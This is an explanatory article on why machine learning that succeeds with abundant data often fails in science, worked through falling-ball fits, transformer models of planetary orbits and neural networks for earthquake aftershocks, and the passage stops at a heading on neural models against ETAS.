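# Why machine learning that succeeds with abundant data often fails on complex scientific problems

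## What data-rich machine learning assumes and what scientific problems lack

Machine learning is a family of methods for building computer models by fitting them to examples instead of writing down their rules. It works very well on images, speech and text, but its record in the sciences is mixed. Some fitted models now beat the best theory in their field. Others do no better than a two-parameter formula, or pass their tests and then fail on a slightly different question.

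A *data-driven model* gets its behaviour from examples, with little or no scientific theory written into it. A *mechanistic model* consists of equations or rules that describe how the system works, as Newton's laws do for a planet's orbit. A *hybrid model* combines mechanistic equations or constraints with parts learned from data. Hybrids appeal to scientists because most scientists have a *partial theory*, which determines some of a system's behaviour but leaves the rest unknown or impractical to compute. For example, a hydrologist knows that water is conserved, but not which path it takes through the soil under a particular hill.

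### How a model is fitted and tested

A machine learning program that distinguishes cats from dogs in photographs is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, often many millions of them. To fit the formula, a computer runs it on a labelled photograph, measures the error, called the training objective or loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After many rounds over many photographs, the formula gets most of them right without anyone programming in features such as ears or whiskers.

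A low error on those photographs proves little, since a formula with enough parameters can memorise them. Researchers therefore fit the model on only some of the examples and score it on the rest. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. Researchers then compare the score with that of a *baseline*, a simple or established method that a new model must beat to show that it adds something.

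All of this assumes that the examples are independent of one another and that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two ways this assumption can fail. If the training examples depend on one another, the measured error may approach the true error more slowly than the theory predicts, or never. If the new cases come from a different source, the measured error estimates the wrong quantity. This second problem is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. *Extrapolation*, prediction for conditions outside the range of the training data, is a severe form of it.

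*Data leakage* can also inflate the test score. It occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during training, and duplicates are enough to cause it. *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (2022) points out that copies can be so common in data scraped from the internet that nearly all the items in a random tenth set aside for testing also appear in the training set. A model that only memorises will then score almost perfectly but fail on future data.

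Images and text suit the assumption well. People take billions of photographs, and next month's will look much like last month's. The assumption holds even more widely for a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, because few requests differ much from its training data. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) notes that for large language models, it has become hard to say which tasks lie inside the training distribution. Training on such broad data is a good way to avoid extrapolation, but scientists often can't get enough data to do it.

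### A billion records and four eruptions

Suppose a hundred seismometers around a volcano each record the motion of the ground a hundred times a second. Over ten years, they produce about three trillion records. If the volcano erupts four times in those ten years, anyone who wants to learn what precedes an eruption has four examples.

The number of *independent observations* is the number of separate conditions or events the data cover, and it can be far smaller than the number of records. Say there are k events with m records each, and any two records from the same event have correlation ρ. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the km records estimate an average only as precisely as km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent records would. With four eruptions, 250 million records around each and a correlation of 0.5, a billion records are equivalent to eight independent ones. Faster sensors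 increase m, but the equivalent number never exceeds k/ρ however large m gets, and only more eruptions would raise that limit.

A random split hides the problem because it puts records taken moments apart in both the training and test sets, so the model is tested on near-copies of its training data. *Experimental Design for Bathymetry Editing* (2020), from a project on seafloor-depth measurements, reports that an initial random split failed because successive records were not independent and the data did not all follow one distribution. For the volcano, a fair test would hold back whole eruptions, but with only four eruptions, the test would be very small.

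### A falling ball, fitted twice

A model can still work with few observations, depending on what else goes into it. Suppose someone drops a ball and records how far it has fallen at five moments during the first second, with each reading off by less than two centimetres.

The first fit is a polynomial of degree four. It has five free coefficients, enough to pass through all five readings exactly:

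s = −2.60t⁴ + 6.25t³ − 0.15t² + 1.55t − 0.14

The second fit uses the school formula for a body falling from rest, s = ½gt², with g unknown. Least squares, which minimises the total squared error, gives g = 9.81 metres per second squared.

| Time (s) | Reading (m) | Polynomial (m) | ½gt² (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | none | 1.22 | 1.23 |
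| 0.6 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.77 |
| 0.8 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| 1.0 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.91 |
| 2.0 | none | 10.71 | 19.62 |
| 3.0 | none | −38.99 | 44.15 |

The polynomial fits the training data better than the formula, with no error. An extra reading at half a second would hardly help to tell the two apart, because their predictions there differ by less than a centimetre, which is within the error of the readings. At three seconds, the formula predicts that the ball has fallen 44 metres, which is correct if there is no air, while the polynomial predicts that it is 39 metres above the hand that dropped it.

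Both fits used the same five readings, so the gap between them comes from *inductive bias*, the assumptions that make a learning method prefer one of the many patterns that fit the data. The polynomial allows almost any smooth curve through the points, and small errors in the readings determine which one it produces. Moving the middle reading by one centimetre changes its prediction at three seconds by 50 metres. The formula allows only parabolas that start from rest, so all five readings help determine a single number, and the same one-centimetre change moves its prediction by two centimetres.

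Neural networks also have a bias. Many are built from units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the network's output is made up of straight pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the predictions of an idealised, very wide network approach a straight line as the input moves away from the data. In experiments with ordinary networks, this happened almost as soon as the input left the training range. A network of this kind that had learned the first second of the ball's fall perfectly would predict that the ball keeps falling at 9.8 metres per second, its speed at the end of that second, and reaches 24.5 metres at three seconds. This prediction is more plausible than the polynomial's but still about 20 metres short.

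Smoother units do not fix this problem. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network of GELU units, which are common in language models, on the curve x² between −3 and 3. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. But how well a neural network extrapolates depends on how well it matches the problem. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate well when the true relationship is linear and the training data cover every direction, and that a two-layer network built from squaring units extrapolates a quadratic.

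The school formula has its own weakness, which is air. de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, worked from video of balls dropped off a bridge in Vancouver, about 35 metres up. They analysed ten balls with two drops each and about 49 height readings per drop, so nearly a thousand records but only twenty falls. To these they fitted four equations:

- constant acceleration;
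- constant acceleration plus drag proportional to speed;
- the same with a further term for the square of speed;
- a deliberately overfitted equation with many terms.

The constant-acceleration equation did badly on the perforated plastic whiffle balls, which air resistance slows a great deal. The other three equations fit the example falls of a golf ball and a whiffle ball about as closely as the measurement noise allowed. When the researchers extended the equations to 15 seconds, the overfitted equation for the golf ball diverged after about seven seconds.

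When de Silva and colleagues fitted an equation to each ball separately, most of the equations included a spurious term for height. They then added one modest piece of knowledge, that the equations for all the balls should share the same kinds of term, and only two terms remained, a constant (gravity) and a term for speed (drag). The data were still not enough to determine how drag works. At most of the recorded speeds, textbook drag grows with the square of speed, yet adding a squared term did not improve the predictions.

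This is a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether the data can single out one parameter value or mechanism among those that fit equally well. In *Position*, McCormick (2026) argues that identifiability normally fails in the settings where modern machine learning does best, those with large numbers of indirect measurements. Many incompatible mechanisms produce practically the same relationships there, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that anyone has found the right one. McCormick offers a general argument, not an experiment, but the dropped balls are a small example of the problem in one of the best-understood systems in physics.

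### The "end of theory" dispute

One could object that the ball example is unfair, since nobody with data on a billion falls of every length would need the formula. Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, made the general version of that argument in a 2008 essay called "The End of Theory". Anderson wrote that the routine of hypothesis, model and test was becoming obsolete in the face of massive data. *Science as a Vocation in the Era of Big Data* quotes the essay's best-known line, "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves."

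Objections came at once. Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a blog post from the university's technology policy centre, granted that enough data can rule out coincidence but argued that it cannot show what causes what. If people who eat spinach have stronger muscles, spinach may build muscle, or weak and ill people may dislike spinach. Whether to recommend spinach depends on which explanation is right.

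Anderson had also credited Peter Norvig, Google's research director, with saying that one can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denied saying this, called the remark silly, and reported that Anderson later explained, "I was going for a reaction." Norvig held that prediction from data always relies on some theory. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000, forecasting about a 50 per cent chance of heads on the next toss assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no effect on coins.

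So the literal claim had few defenders, perhaps not even its author. A milder version has lasted much better. One example is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on hand-built knowledge. The more interesting replies also apply to this milder version.

Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016) argued in *Big data need big theory too* that machine learning should do well where the quantity of interest varies smoothly and depends on few variables. Where it varies abruptly, they argued, no practical amount of data is enough. For example, measuring the height of a golf course at random points is unlikely to reveal the holes. In biology and medicine, systems can vary in so many ways that even big datasets cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

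Succi and Coveney (2018) also argue in *Big Data* that adding data can reduce error much more slowly in nonlinear systems. For independent measurements with moderate spread, the error of an average falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of measurements, so halving it takes four times the data. In nonlinear systems, one event changes the conditions for the next, and extreme events are much more common. For quantities that depend mostly on the extremes, Succi and Coveney expect the error to fall more like N^(−1/q), where q is larger the more weight the extremes carry. With q = 8, halving the error takes 256 times the data. They present this rate as likely, not proven, and q = 8 is a pessimistic choice, but it is hard to dispute that the error falls more slowly when extremes carry more weight. They add that no data set is big enough for systems in which small inaccuracies grow.

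These arguments work well against Anderson. They have aged less well as a guide to what fitted models can do, and one of the critics, Succi, has come close to saying so. In *A new kind of science*, Hansen and Succi (2026) measure a theory by the ratio of data points to free parameters. For the ball, the ratio is five with the school formula and one with the polynomial. Large language models have a ratio far below one, so by the traditional rule they should fail on new cases, but Hansen and Succi concede that they often work anyway. They remain wary of the hype and think that science loses something when prediction replaces insight. They favour combining simulations based on physical understanding with machine learning's ability to search very high-dimensional spaces. This is more a change of tone than of position, since Succi and Coveney had already called for a merger of big data and big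 theory in 2018.

### Four places where knowledge can enter

Karpatne, Atluri and colleagues (2016) observed in *Theory-guided Data Science* that machine learning methods with great commercial success had achieved only limited success in science. One reason they gave is that scientific problems tend to have many variables, relationships that change over time, and few representative examples, so a spurious pattern can look good on both the training and test sets. The other is that scientists want an explanation, which a black-box model doesn't provide even when it is accurate.

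They proposed judging a model by its consistency with known science as well as by its accuracy and simplicity. A flexible family of models usually contains one close to the truth, but small changes in the data lead to very different fits, as they did with the polynomial. Ruling out models that contradict established science makes the fit more stable and still leaves a model close to the truth. This works only if the science is right. Assuming constant acceleration, for example, gives a very stable but wrong fit to the motion of a whiffle ball.

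Knowledge can enter a model in four places:

- In the training data, researchers can add examples computed from theory, such as simulated falls that last ten seconds.
- In the architecture, they can choose a structure that suits the problem or obeys a known rule whatever the parameters, such as a network of squaring units for a quadratic law.
- In the training objective, they can add a penalty for predictions that break a known law, such as a ball that accelerates faster than gravity allows.
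- In equations with a learned part, they can keep the terms they trust and fit only what is missing, for example by taking gravity from Newton and drag from the data.

Training with simulated examples or penalties makes a model more likely to follow a rule but doesn't guarantee it, and may have little effect on inputs far from those used in training. A rule built into the architecture or the equations holds for every input, which helps greatly if the rule is correct and does harm if it is wrong.

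## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

When a fitted model fails on a scientific problem, it is usually hard to tell why. There may have been too little data, or the theory used to judge the model may be incomplete. Planetary orbits avoid both problems, because researchers can simulate as many solar systems as they need and physicists have known the law of gravity since 1687. Researchers can therefore check what a model has learned as well as how accurately it predicts.

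### One orbit, many rules

Under Newton's law of gravitation, a star of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at a distance r attract each other with the force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Dividing by the planet's mass gives its acceleration, Gm₁/r². The planet's mass has cancelled out, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same path around a much heavier star, although the forces on them differ.

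Quite different laws can also produce the same orbit. Suppose the only known planet circles its star once a year at a distance of one astronomical unit (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Any attraction of the right strength at 1 AU will keep it on that circle, no matter how the attraction changes farther out. We could tell these laws apart only by observing a second planet at another distance, say 4 AU.

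| Rule | Orbital period at 1 AU | Pull at 4 AU compared with 1 AU | Orbital period at 4 AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull falls as 1/r² (Newton) | 1 year | 1/16 | 8 years |
| Pull falls as 1/r³ | 1 year | 1/64 | 16 years |
| Pull grows in proportion to r | 1 year | 4 times | 1 year |
| Repeat the last lap | 1 year | no force in the rule | unknown until the planet completes a lap |

Data on orbits of many sizes would eliminate the two wrong force laws but not Kepler's rules, which are older than Newton's laws and purely geometric. Kepler's rules state that a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Anyone who has seen enough of an orbit can fit the ellipse and predict the planet's later positions without computing a force. For a single planet and a heavy star, the predictions are the same as Newton's. Kepler's rules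 fail when a second planet pulls the first one off its ellipse, and they don't give the forces.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had a star and up to ten planets, with positions recorded at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words, so the network predicted a planet's next position the way a language model predicts the next word. The network had 109 million parameters, and its training data contained 20 billion of these "words".

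The model predicted orbits very accurately in solar systems outside its training data, with an R² (the share of the variation that a model accounts for) above 0.9999. Compared with a baseline that predicts the planet will stay where it is, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times lower one step ahead and about 1,000 times lower a hundred steps ahead.

However, a network could predict these orbits with zero error without representing any force. The simulated planets did not pull on each other, so Kepler's laws described their orbits exactly. The simulation placed each planet by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time.

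### How the inductive bias probe works

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, everything that happens next depends on the system's state, which for one planet and its star consists of six numbers: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. A network with a Newtonian inductive bias should therefore give similar answers for similar states, whatever the new task is. The test has five steps:

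1. The researchers invent a quantity that depends only on the state, by adding up the six numbers with random weights, and compute it for 100 examples.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. They repeat this with new random weights until they have 100 fine-tuned copies, and run every copy on the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, they average the squared difference between a copy's two predictions over all the copies. A small average means that the copies treat the two inputs as alike.
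5. They do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state instead of a list of positions, and compare the results.

In symbols, step 4 computes the average of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))² over the small datasets D, where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on D. It doesn't score the copies' accuracy, because 100 examples leave many reasonable ways to extrapolate. If the network generalised from the state, its averages would match the oracle's, but they were far off. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

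The planet's mass is part of the state but can't be inferred from its path, which may make this test unfair. Vafa and colleagues largely addressed this problem in a second experiment. They trained a new network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move visibly, and gave it two labelled moments from each test orbit. The network still performed poorly.

### Five formulas for one force

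The researchers also tested forces directly by fine-tuning the network on the eight planets of our solar system, with the correct force given at 1 per cent of the recorded moments. It predicted the forces at the other moments poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that fit its predictions.

Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits data, varying the form of the equation as well as its numbers. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), which applied the technique to the orbit of Mars, describes three approaches: choosing a few terms from a fixed list, evolving formulas by genetic programming, and testing the data for properties such as symmetry that allow the problem to be split into easier ones. Vafa and colleagues used PySR, an evolutionary program that rewards accuracy and penalises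 length. The penalty matters because a long enough formula can fit almost anything, as with the polynomial fitted to the falling ball.

On five samples of solar systems, PySR returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when applied to an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states.

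The forces the network predicted did not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, but that may be reading too much into the formulas. A formula search always returns a formula, so if the predictions follow no simple law, it will return a different odd one each time.

### Gravity from a network with Newton built in

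Three years earlier, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had recovered the law of gravity with the same search program and far less variety in the data. They used a single solar system, ours, with 31 bodies and 30 years of positions from NASA. (These positions come from orbits that astronomers have fitted to observations, so they are much cleaner than raw telescope data.)

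The main difference was the network. Lemos and colleagues used a graph network, in which each body is a node and each pair of bodies is connected by an edge. A small neural network computed an interaction for every edge from the displacement between the two bodies. The rest of the structure came from Newton:

- the interaction on one body was equal and opposite to that on the other, which is his third law;
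- the program added up the interactions on each body and divided by an adjustable number to get its acceleration, which is his second law, with the adjustable number as the mass.

The researchers also rotated the data at random during training, so that no direction in space was special. The model had to learn the masses and the form of the interaction from the data.

After training, the researchers applied PySR to the edge network alone. Out of more than a hundred million candidates, the best-scoring formula was Newton's law. It predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. When they replaced the edge network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moon. A body's mass cancels out of the equation for its own acceleration,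 so it has to be inferred from the body's pull on others.

So the program rediscovered one law, but it already contained two others. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that no one can discover a theory without some assumptions. Their network also had no way to imitate Kepler, because it received the bodies' positions at only a single moment and so had no curve to continue.

### When a transformer learns ellipses and when it learns forces

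Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this structure a network needs. Their paper *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply to Vafa and colleagues, tested three much weaker assumptions in an ordinary transformer.

The first concerns space. The network treats each of the 7,000 bins as a separate word, so it has to learn from data which ones are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that it had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a bin's position had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. In a simpler task with sine waves, the shortfall in R² scaled as V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the amount of data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same R². Using fewer bins or feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers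 helps.

With ordinary numbers, small errors accumulate until the predicted planet falls into its sun or flies away. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins at every data size. Without noise, bins could work better when data were plentiful, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had found bins to be better.

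With these two changes, the network predicted well but still did not learn Newton's law of gravity. Given 100 past positions, it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. The third change limited the input to the two latest positions, which raised the R² for force to about 0.999 and lowered it for the ellipse to about 0.9.

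The reason is visible in the standard approximation for a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions determine every term on the right-hand side of the equation except the acceleration. The network therefore has to compute the acceleration, which is force divided by mass. Two points are also too few to fit an ellipse without using the law of motion.

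This neat result depends on a simplification, because Liu and colleagues gave every orbit the same star. If the stars had different masses, as they did in Vafa's data, two positions would not be enough, because a planet with the same position and velocity accelerates more around a heavier star. The network would need at least one more position to determine how strongly the star pulls. Choosing a window of two positions also takes some knowledge of mechanics, though much less than Lemos and colleagues built in.

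The network with the long window also predicted more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Machine learning researchers normally choose between networks by prediction error, which here would lead them to pick the network that fits ellipses, as Kepler did, over the one that computes forces.

Changing the training objective has had mixed effects. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins but trained a transformer to also estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Its mean squared error in position fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², although results for the plain network varied widely between training runs. A different network, with distances and relative motions built in, had an even lower error of 0.06 AU², but its orbits conserved angular momentum less well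 than those of the simpler network it was meant to improve.

Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on forces. The best of nine versions raised the average agreement between predicted and true force directions from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. A score of 0.54 corresponds to a force pointing about 57 degrees away from the correct direction, which is always toward the star.

### Whether the test destroys the evidence

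The most serious objection to Vafa's experiment is that fine-tuning may erase the physics it is supposed to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (*The Observer Effect in World Models*, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout to its internal activity. The readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91 on systems outside the training range, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, and the network's internal record of speed and distance was weaker afterward. A formula search on the readout found a 1/r² term plus a leftover term.

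This is good evidence that the network contained more information about forces than Vafa's test suggested, but weaker evidence that it used Newton's law. The readout's typical error was still about 25 per cent, and Liu's ellipse-fitting network also contained a fair approximation of the force. Force depends on position, so any network that tracks positions well will contain something that correlates with force. Vafa and colleagues had already made a similar point, that a readout cannot show whether a network relies on the information extracted from it.

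Neither side disputes that the fine-tuned network predicts forces badly. This matters in practice because people usually adapt such models by fine-tuning them. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) take the orbit experiment as evidence that researchers must encourage a model to learn mechanisms during training and can't just extract them afterwards. Liu's results fit that view better than Internò's do.

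### Larger general models

Results from a transformer trained only on orbits may be weak evidence about large language models, which are trained on physics textbooks and can write and run programs. In a small test of this, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions in five solar systems and about 2 per cent of the force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the models date from 2025, and five systems is a very small sample.

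Newer tests let models experiment, and they change the physical laws so that remembering Newton's isn't enough. *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) altered gravity in some of its simulated systems. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) went further with 22 simulated worlds, some with unusual force laws and others with invisible particles or extra dimensions. A model places test particles, observes noisy trajectories, and then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. To pass, it needs a low prediction error and a high score for its explanation, which another language model grades against an expert's rubric.

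Given five attempts per world, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 50 per cent of the worlds and GPT-5.5 passed 36 per cent. GPT-5.4, the previous version, passed under 5 per cent. This is strong evidence against treating the orbit experiment as a limit on neural networks in general. The newer models can find a force law that appears in no textbook, and they are improving quickly. They work much as a physicist would, proposing equations and testing them, which the orbit transformer could not do.

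The gap between prediction and explanation remains. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of the eleven models, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave better explanations. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its numbers. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a related weakness on real scientific data, where weaker models came up with candidate laws as good as those of the leading models but then submitted worse ones.

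In all of these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put 12 models in simulated rooms of balls and boxes and invited them to explore. Most of the rooms had one altered physical law. GPT-6-Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7 per cent of runs, and the other 11 models never did both. When GPT-6-Astra was given a clue and explicitly told to look for a law, its rate rose to 28.6 per cent. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 did not help, because the model usually stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions still open.

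## Earthquake aftershocks: a neural network matched by two parameters

Seismologists don't have the unlimited data of the orbit experiments, or a complete law to check answers against. They can't rerun an earthquake, they can rarely measure the stress on a fault ten kilometres down, and large earthquakes are rare. But they have a few simple rules that describe aftershocks well and serve as baselines for new models.

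### What seismologists already know

The Gutenberg–Richter law describes the mix of earthquake sizes. If N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or above in some region and period, then

log₁₀ N = A − bm

where A depends on how active the region is and b is usually close to 1. A region with 100 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above therefore has about ten of magnitude 5 or above and one of magnitude 6 or above.

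The Omori–Utsu law describes how aftershocks die away. At time t after the main earthquake, or mainshock, they occur at the rate

n(t) = K / (t + c)^p

where K is larger for larger mainshocks, c is a short delay and p is close to 1. After ten days, the rate is about a tenth of what it was after one day.

Neither law covers where aftershocks occur. The usual physical approach to that question is Coulomb stress change. A fault that slips deforms the rock around it and so changes the stress on other faults nearby. For one of those faults, the change is

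ΔCFS = Δτ + fΔσ

where Δτ is the change in the shear stress that drives slip, Δσ is the change in the stress across the fault (positive if it unclamps the fault), and f is a friction coefficient. A positive total brings the fault closer to failure. Maps of this quantity typically show lobes of raised stress beyond the ends of the rupture and "stress shadows" alongside it, where aftershocks should be rare.

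The standard forecasting model is ETAS, short for epidemic-type aftershock sequence. It treats every earthquake, not just the mainshock, as a possible trigger of later ones, so aftershocks have aftershocks of their own. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, use a version in which the expected rate of earthquakes at time t and place x is

λ(t, x) = μ + Σ P(mᵢ) · T(t − tᵢ) · S(rᵢ, mᵢ)

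The sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, where earthquake i had magnitude mᵢ, happened at time tᵢ and was a distance rᵢ from x. The terms are:

- μ, a constant background rate;
- P(m) = k·e^(a(m − M_c)), which makes larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks (M_c is the smallest magnitude that the earthquake catalogue records completely);
- T(s) = e^(−s/τ) / (s + c)^(1+ω), the Omori–Utsu decay with a cutoff at very long times;
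- S(r, m) = 1 / (r² + d·e^(γ(m − M_c)))^(1+ρ), which falls with distance and spreads wider for larger earthquakes.

ETAS has only nine parameters to estimate from data, and government agencies in several countries use it to forecast earthquakes. But seismologists agree that it is wrong in several ways, as Stockman and colleagues note. In ETAS, an earthquake can only raise the rate of later earthquakes, and the background rate never changes. The aftershocks of each earthquake spread out in a circle, while real ones tend to line up along faults. A flexible model that learns from data might do better on all three.

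### The 2018 network and its score

In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) looked for a rule that predicts where aftershocks occur better than Coulomb stress does. They used 118 mainshocks and 199 published models of how the faults slipped, since some earthquakes have several competing models. They divided the rock around each rupture into five-kilometre cubes, out to 100 kilometres horizontally and down to a depth of 50 kilometres, and labelled each cube by whether it had an aftershock within a year.

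For each cube, the researchers calculated how the mainshock had changed the stress. Stress has six independent components, and the network received the absolute value of each and the negative of that value, 12 inputs in all. It had six hidden layers of 50 units each and 13,451 parameters in total. The researchers trained it on about three quarters of the mainshocks (more than 131,000 mainshock–aftershock pairs) and tested it on the rest (more than 30,000 pairs).

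On the test set, the network had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb stress. AUC stands for "area under the curve". If we flag every cube that a model scores above some threshold, the curve plots the share of cubes with aftershocks that we catch against the share of cubes without aftershocks that we wrongly flag, as the threshold is lowered. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen cube with aftershocks scores higher than a randomly chosen cube without them, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The network therefore ranked about 85 per cent of such pairs correctly, and Coulomb stress about 58 per cent.

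When an event is rare, a model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. Only 1.8 per cent of the training cubes contained an aftershock. Of the test cubes that the network flagged at its standard threshold, 6 per cent contained one, compared with 3 per cent of those flagged using Coulomb stress. The number of cubes also makes the evidence look more extensive than it is, much as the number of seismometer records did for the volcano. The training set had 4.7 million cubes but only about 90 mainshocks.

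*Nature* headlined its news story "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks". DeVries was more modest, calling the work "a motivating beginning, rather than an ending" in *OK computer* (2018), a report by the news agency AFP.

### What the two parameters mean

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reran the analysis with a logistic regression, which is the same as a neural network with a single unit. Its formula for the probability of an aftershock in a cube is

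P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x))

where x is a single measure of the stress change, such as the sum of the absolute values of the six components. The parameter β₁ determines how steeply the probability rises when the stress change grows tenfold, and β₀ determines where it crosses one half. With these two parameters, Mignan and Broccardo got an AUC of 0.85. At the standard threshold, 5.4 per cent of the flagged cubes had aftershocks, the same as when they reran the large network.

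The simple model did not need two fitted parameters to reach its AUC of 0.85. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cubes, and changing either parameter leaves the ranking the same as long as β₁ is positive. The score therefore comes entirely from the stress measure. DeVries and colleagues themselves reported an AUC of 0.847 for the largest change in shear stress, without any fitting.

The measures that work well have something in common. They ignore whether the stress change pushes a fault toward failure or away from it, so they are mostly large near the rupture and small far away. Mignan and Broccardo therefore tried leaving out stress altogether. They used the distance r from the rupture and the average slip d on the fault, both in metres:

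P = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

The AUC rose slightly, to 0.86. This version has three parameters, and they have a simple meaning. Converting the logarithms gives, almost exactly,

odds of an aftershock ≈ 24 km × √d / r

with d in metres and r now in kilometres. The odds halve when the distance doubles, and they double when the slip is four times as large. After an earthquake with one metre of slip, they are even at 24 kilometres and about one to four at 100 kilometres. (These odds are for training data with equal numbers of aftershock cubes and empty ones. If 1.8 per cent of cubes have aftershocks, "even odds" corresponds to a real chance of about 2 per cent.)

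The formula doesn't depend on direction, so it forecasts aftershocks all around the rupture. The large network had learned much the same pattern. For a simple straight fault, it predicted higher risk within about ten kilometres on all sides. Coulomb stress performs badly because it predicts reduced risk right next to the rupture, where many aftershocks occur.

### Leakage, and what the authors were trying to show

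Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at DataRobot, objected instead to data leakage. In Towards Data Science's *Stand Up for Best Practices*, Shah describes sending *Nature* an analysis that found leakage and poor model selection. According to Shah, the journal replied in January 2019 that it saw no need for a correction, because the authors mainly wanted insight into nature and were less concerned with the details of the algorithm. Synced (2019) reported that the authors' response was sometimes acerbic and questioned Shah's knowledge of earthquakes.

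DeVries and colleagues took the precaution of splitting the data by mainshock, so that slip models of the same earthquake could not appear in both the training and test sets. They also repeated the analysis 20 times with one slip model per mainshock. The network's lowest AUC was 0.78, and in 18 of the 20 runs it did at least slightly better than the two best-known single stress measures.

The split between training and test earthquakes doesn't rule out leakage. The data included the Joshua Tree and Landers earthquakes, which struck neighbouring parts of California about two months apart in 1992. Because aftershocks were counted for a year after each earthquake, the same aftershock can count for both. If a random split puts one earthquake in the training set and the other in the test set, the model is tested on some of the aftershocks it was trained on.

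But the main result doesn't depend on leakage, because a stress measure with no fitted parameters can't benefit from it. If leakage did inflate the network's score, the network's true performance was worse than the simple measure's.

The choice of baseline matters more. DeVries and colleagues used the network partly as a guide, comparing its output with 40 known quantities. They found that three simple stress measures each explained more than 98 per cent of the output's variation on an idealised fault. This was a reasonable use of a neural network, and they reported it openly. But as Mignan and Broccardo point out, the same group had already published AUCs of about 0.85 for such measures in 2017. The network improved on that baseline by only about 0.001.

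### Neural models against ETAS

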